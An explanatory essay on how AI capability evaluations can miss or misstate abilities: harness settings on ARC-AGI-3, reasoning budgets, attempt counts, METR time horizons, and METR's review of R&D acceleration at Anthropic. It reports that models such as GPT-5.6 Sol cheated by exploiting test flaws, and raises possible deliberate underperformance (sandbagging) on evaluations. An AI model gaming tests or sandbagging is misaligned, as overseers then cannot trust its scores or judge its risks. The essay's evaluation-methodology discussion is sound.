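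How far the gains of 2024 extended depends partly on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's post on Claudiness describes two possible worlds, in which the index would look much the same. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because well-funded companies work on all of them at once.

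The author thinks the second dimension is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that is right, the 2024 jump may have been large in mathematics and code but much smaller in areas that developers had focused on less.

Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual, using questions the models haven't seen. If models improved on it in step with the general index, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the companies trained their models on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. The choice of benchmark could also bias the answer, because benchmarks that the best models do badly on tend to attract more attention.

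## Can the newer tests miss a capability too?

MMLU scores barely changed when reasoning models arrived because few of the questions needed long reasoning. A test of agents can miss an improvement even when every task requires the improved ability, because scores also depend on the software around the model, how much work the evaluators let it do, and whether any of the tasks are long enough to challenge it.

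### A harness designed for other models

In September 2024, METR tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on autonomous tasks and AI research. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR couldn't confidently put an upper bound on what the two models could do.

The doubts came from how the models failed. The models reasoned and planned well, and a few changes to the harness had already raised their scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. A model that works out the right plan but types a command in the wrong format gets the same score as a model with no plan.

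METR's later estimates suggest that the doubts were justified. In its first series of time horizons, o1-preview was slightly ahead of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's page for o1-preview shows a wider gap, with about 20 minutes for o1-preview and 11 for Claude. Both the tasks and the harness changed, so we can't say how much of o1-preview's ability the first tests missed.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the model's memory

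ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles of ARC Prize's earlier tests with simple two-dimensional games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that takes too many actions loses points even if it finishes the game.

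In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it credits with solving long-standing problems in mathematics, had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

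OpenAI then kept the reasoning, and summarised older material instead of deleting it, a technique called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.)

The gap was just as striking for GPT-6 Astra that September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

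The Standard harness may have hidden an ability Astra already had. According to ARC Prize, the adapter only lets the model keep what it has already worked out, and gives it no information about the games. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (pieces of text) with the adapter. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from Sol's results and recommends that evaluators use the same settings as its own products.

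The other reading is that the harness did part of the task. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. That result is also hard to explain under the simplest version of the first reading, since a model that does no private reasoning should have little reasoning to preserve. Compaction may explain most of the gain at that setting. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage with the minimal harness, where it has to decide for itself what to write down.

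I think the two readings conflict less than they seem to, because keeping good notes is also a skill, and Astra was evidently worse at it than at the games. The 99.9% is the better guide to what a customer or an attacker could get out of Astra, since OpenAI sells the model with those settings available, while the 62.7% is better for comparing models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own coverage did so. The like-for-like gain is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

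Other harnesses add more than memory. ARC Prize also tried Astra in one called PRO-LONG, where it could run code, and Astra wrote map readers, search programs and planners for individual games. The human testers had nothing like this, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Strands Agents, which makes an agent harness, claims to have reached 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, which otherwise scored 30.16%. If this claim about its own product holds up, a model that looked far behind Astra could also finish the games with suitable software.

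### Limits on thinking, money and attempts

Evaluators also have to decide when to stop a model. ARC Prize's results for Astra at six levels of reasoning effort show how much one such choice can matter. The costs are for the whole set of games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
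| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, an evaluator who tested Astra only at low effort would have reported less than a third of its best score. With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. Extra thinking seems to have partly made up for the lost memory, so evaluators can't assume that a budget's effect in one harness holds in another.

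Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, so its score didn't rise steadily with effort. The run at maximum effort was also the cheapest in both harnesses, presumably because more reasoning before each move led to fewer wasted moves. A cap on spending and a cap on reasoning can therefore affect a score in opposite ways.

Test budgets are often tiny compared with those in real use. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Shi and colleagues' agent tests cost about a dollar per attempt. The comparison is loose because a researcher's daily total covers many jobs, but a one-dollar attempt may be weak evidence of what an agent can do with a thousand times as much.

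The number of attempts matters most when a single success is enough, as it would be for someone breaking into a computer network. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

METR typically gives a model about eight attempts at each task, so its tests can miss a capability that the model shows only rarely. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time, but someone who lets it try 100 times has a 63% chance of success. Eight failures rule out only success rates above about 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. These figures assume that attempts are independent. In practice, repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so extra tries often help less than the figures imply.

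### Too few long tasks

Of the 228 tasks that METR was using to estimate time horizons in January 2026, only 31 would take a skilled person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks would take 16 hours or more.

On the simple curve that fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). A model with a 48-hour horizon should therefore complete 75% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 144-hour horizon should complete 90%. On five such tasks, the two models would average 3.75 and 4.5 successes, a difference of less than one task even though the second model's horizon is three times as long.

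This makes the result depend heavily on how evaluators score a few attempts. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, where a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. On the same simple curve, those horizons imply success rates of 41%, 82% and 94% on a 16-hour task. The horizon is lower if cheating attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes, and neither choice is clearly right, since a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly.

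Adding tasks can make the estimates less uncertain, but it can also shift them. METR's January revision more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore better evidence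 of how fast horizons are growing than of how long any one horizon is.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal attributes both figures to The Information, so they are third-hand.

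### Work that a program can't mark

Longer tasks don't help a test detect an ability that software can't score. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers judge the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain hard to establish trends on work like this.

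In these areas, the usual tests may make models look better than they are. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI, whose agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

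With the middle of each range as the task length, the simple curve gives a horizon of about 55 minutes in March and roughly three hours in October. Both are far below a working week, but the increase implies that the horizon doubled about every four months, close to the rate on METR's tests. Naam finds much slower growth in the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Both calculations could be right if agents are getting better at difficult jobs faster than they are becoming dependable.

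OpenAI's figures also vary a great deal with the kind of work, so no single horizon can describe all of an agent's abilities. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

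Evaluators have named several abilities that their tests cover badly or not at all:

- Judgment in research, such as choosing a new direction, where nobody can check the answer quickly.
- Working with other people. METR's original tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take months involve colleagues.
- Open-ended invention. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.
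- An AI system's ability to improve its own successors, which ARC Prize is considering for its next tests.
- Getting better at something over a long series of games. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the evidence on this "surprisingly patchy".

### What a low score means for safety decisions

A low score shows only that a model didn't do a task with the harness, budget and attempts it was given, while a legitimate high score shows that it can. Before concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators need reasons to believe that other people couldn't get much better results from the model and that the test includes the dangerous part of the work.

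Evaluators also need to know that the model wasn't performing below its ability. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities or trained the model in a way that would make the results misleading. An outside evaluator can't easily check this from test scores.

The American and British AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release and warned readers not to take the results as an indication of whether the system was safe or appropriate to release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They had only partially assessed one version, in a particular set of domains, and an updated version might behave differently.

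But a low score is still evidence that a model's abilities are limited. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR wrote that agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks. It therefore treated its estimates as rough upper bounds on real-world ability and compared them with the level a given threat would require. This makes sense when the estimate is far below that level. If a model fails at jobs that take an hour, a somewhat better harness probably won't make it capable of a project that takes months.

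The argument is much weaker when a model is near a threshold. Changing two settings tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and errors in the human times alone could change a time horizon estimate by a factor of two. So a model that appears to have half the ability a threat requires may already have enough.

### Changing what goes into a test

Epoch AI argues that the usual recipe for a reasoning test is obsolete. The tasks consist only of text, take an expert no more than a few hours, are easy to grade, and are things human experts do better than AI. Its May 2026 article recommends giving up at least one of these features:

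- Text only. Epoch AI's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%.
- Short tasks. A test could ask for a C compiler (software that turns programs written in C into instructions for a computer) as good as the ones people use, or follow a model through a long run of card games.
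- Easy grading. Evaluators can borrow judges from professions that already mark people's work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions.
- Human superiority. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but for which a program can check a proposed solution.

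Other tests apply the same ideas. OSWorld 2.0 has longer computer-use tasks than the original OSWorld, and FrontierMath Erdős also uses unsolved research problems.

Tests made of unsolved problems have no ceiling at human level, and solving one is strong evidence of ability. But failure means very little, because a model can improve a lot and still score almost nothing when the questions are too hard, as o3 did on ARC-AGI-2. Epoch AI suggests avoiding this with tests that ask models to make something as good as possible. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much models can speed up numerical programs, so even a partial improvement raises the score.

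None of these changes fixes a poor harness or a small budget. Longer tasks probably make both problems worse, because a model that keeps losing its notes will lose more work over a week than over an hour. A better remedy is to publish results under several conditions. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses on its leaderboard, clearly labelled. The obstacle is cost. Epoch AI acknowledges that the new kinds of test take more time and money to create, and running each one under several conditions adds to the expense.

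### Studying the work inside a laboratory

Evaluators can also look directly at what AI is doing for the companies that build it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work in which four researchers interviewed staff and examined internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. Staff mostly used AI to assist researchers, not replace them.

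Even a perfect test misses a capability if evaluators can't run it on the best model. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times for the acceleration, and METR's equivalent figure rose to 1.9 because it included the unreleased models. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who saw only the public models could still argue that there had been one sudden jump and otherwise no change in pace.

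However, the main estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR warns that such an index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. In polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

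The estimate matters because Anthropic plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The 95% interval around the 1.9 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so the index can't establish whether the true figure was above or below two.

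Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help others go faster and increase the risks that worry METR.

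Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports that some critics doubt METR can act as an independent check, because it can't study Anthropic without the company's cooperation. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, but companies decide for themselves how much such evaluators can see, so Anthropic could still withdraw it.
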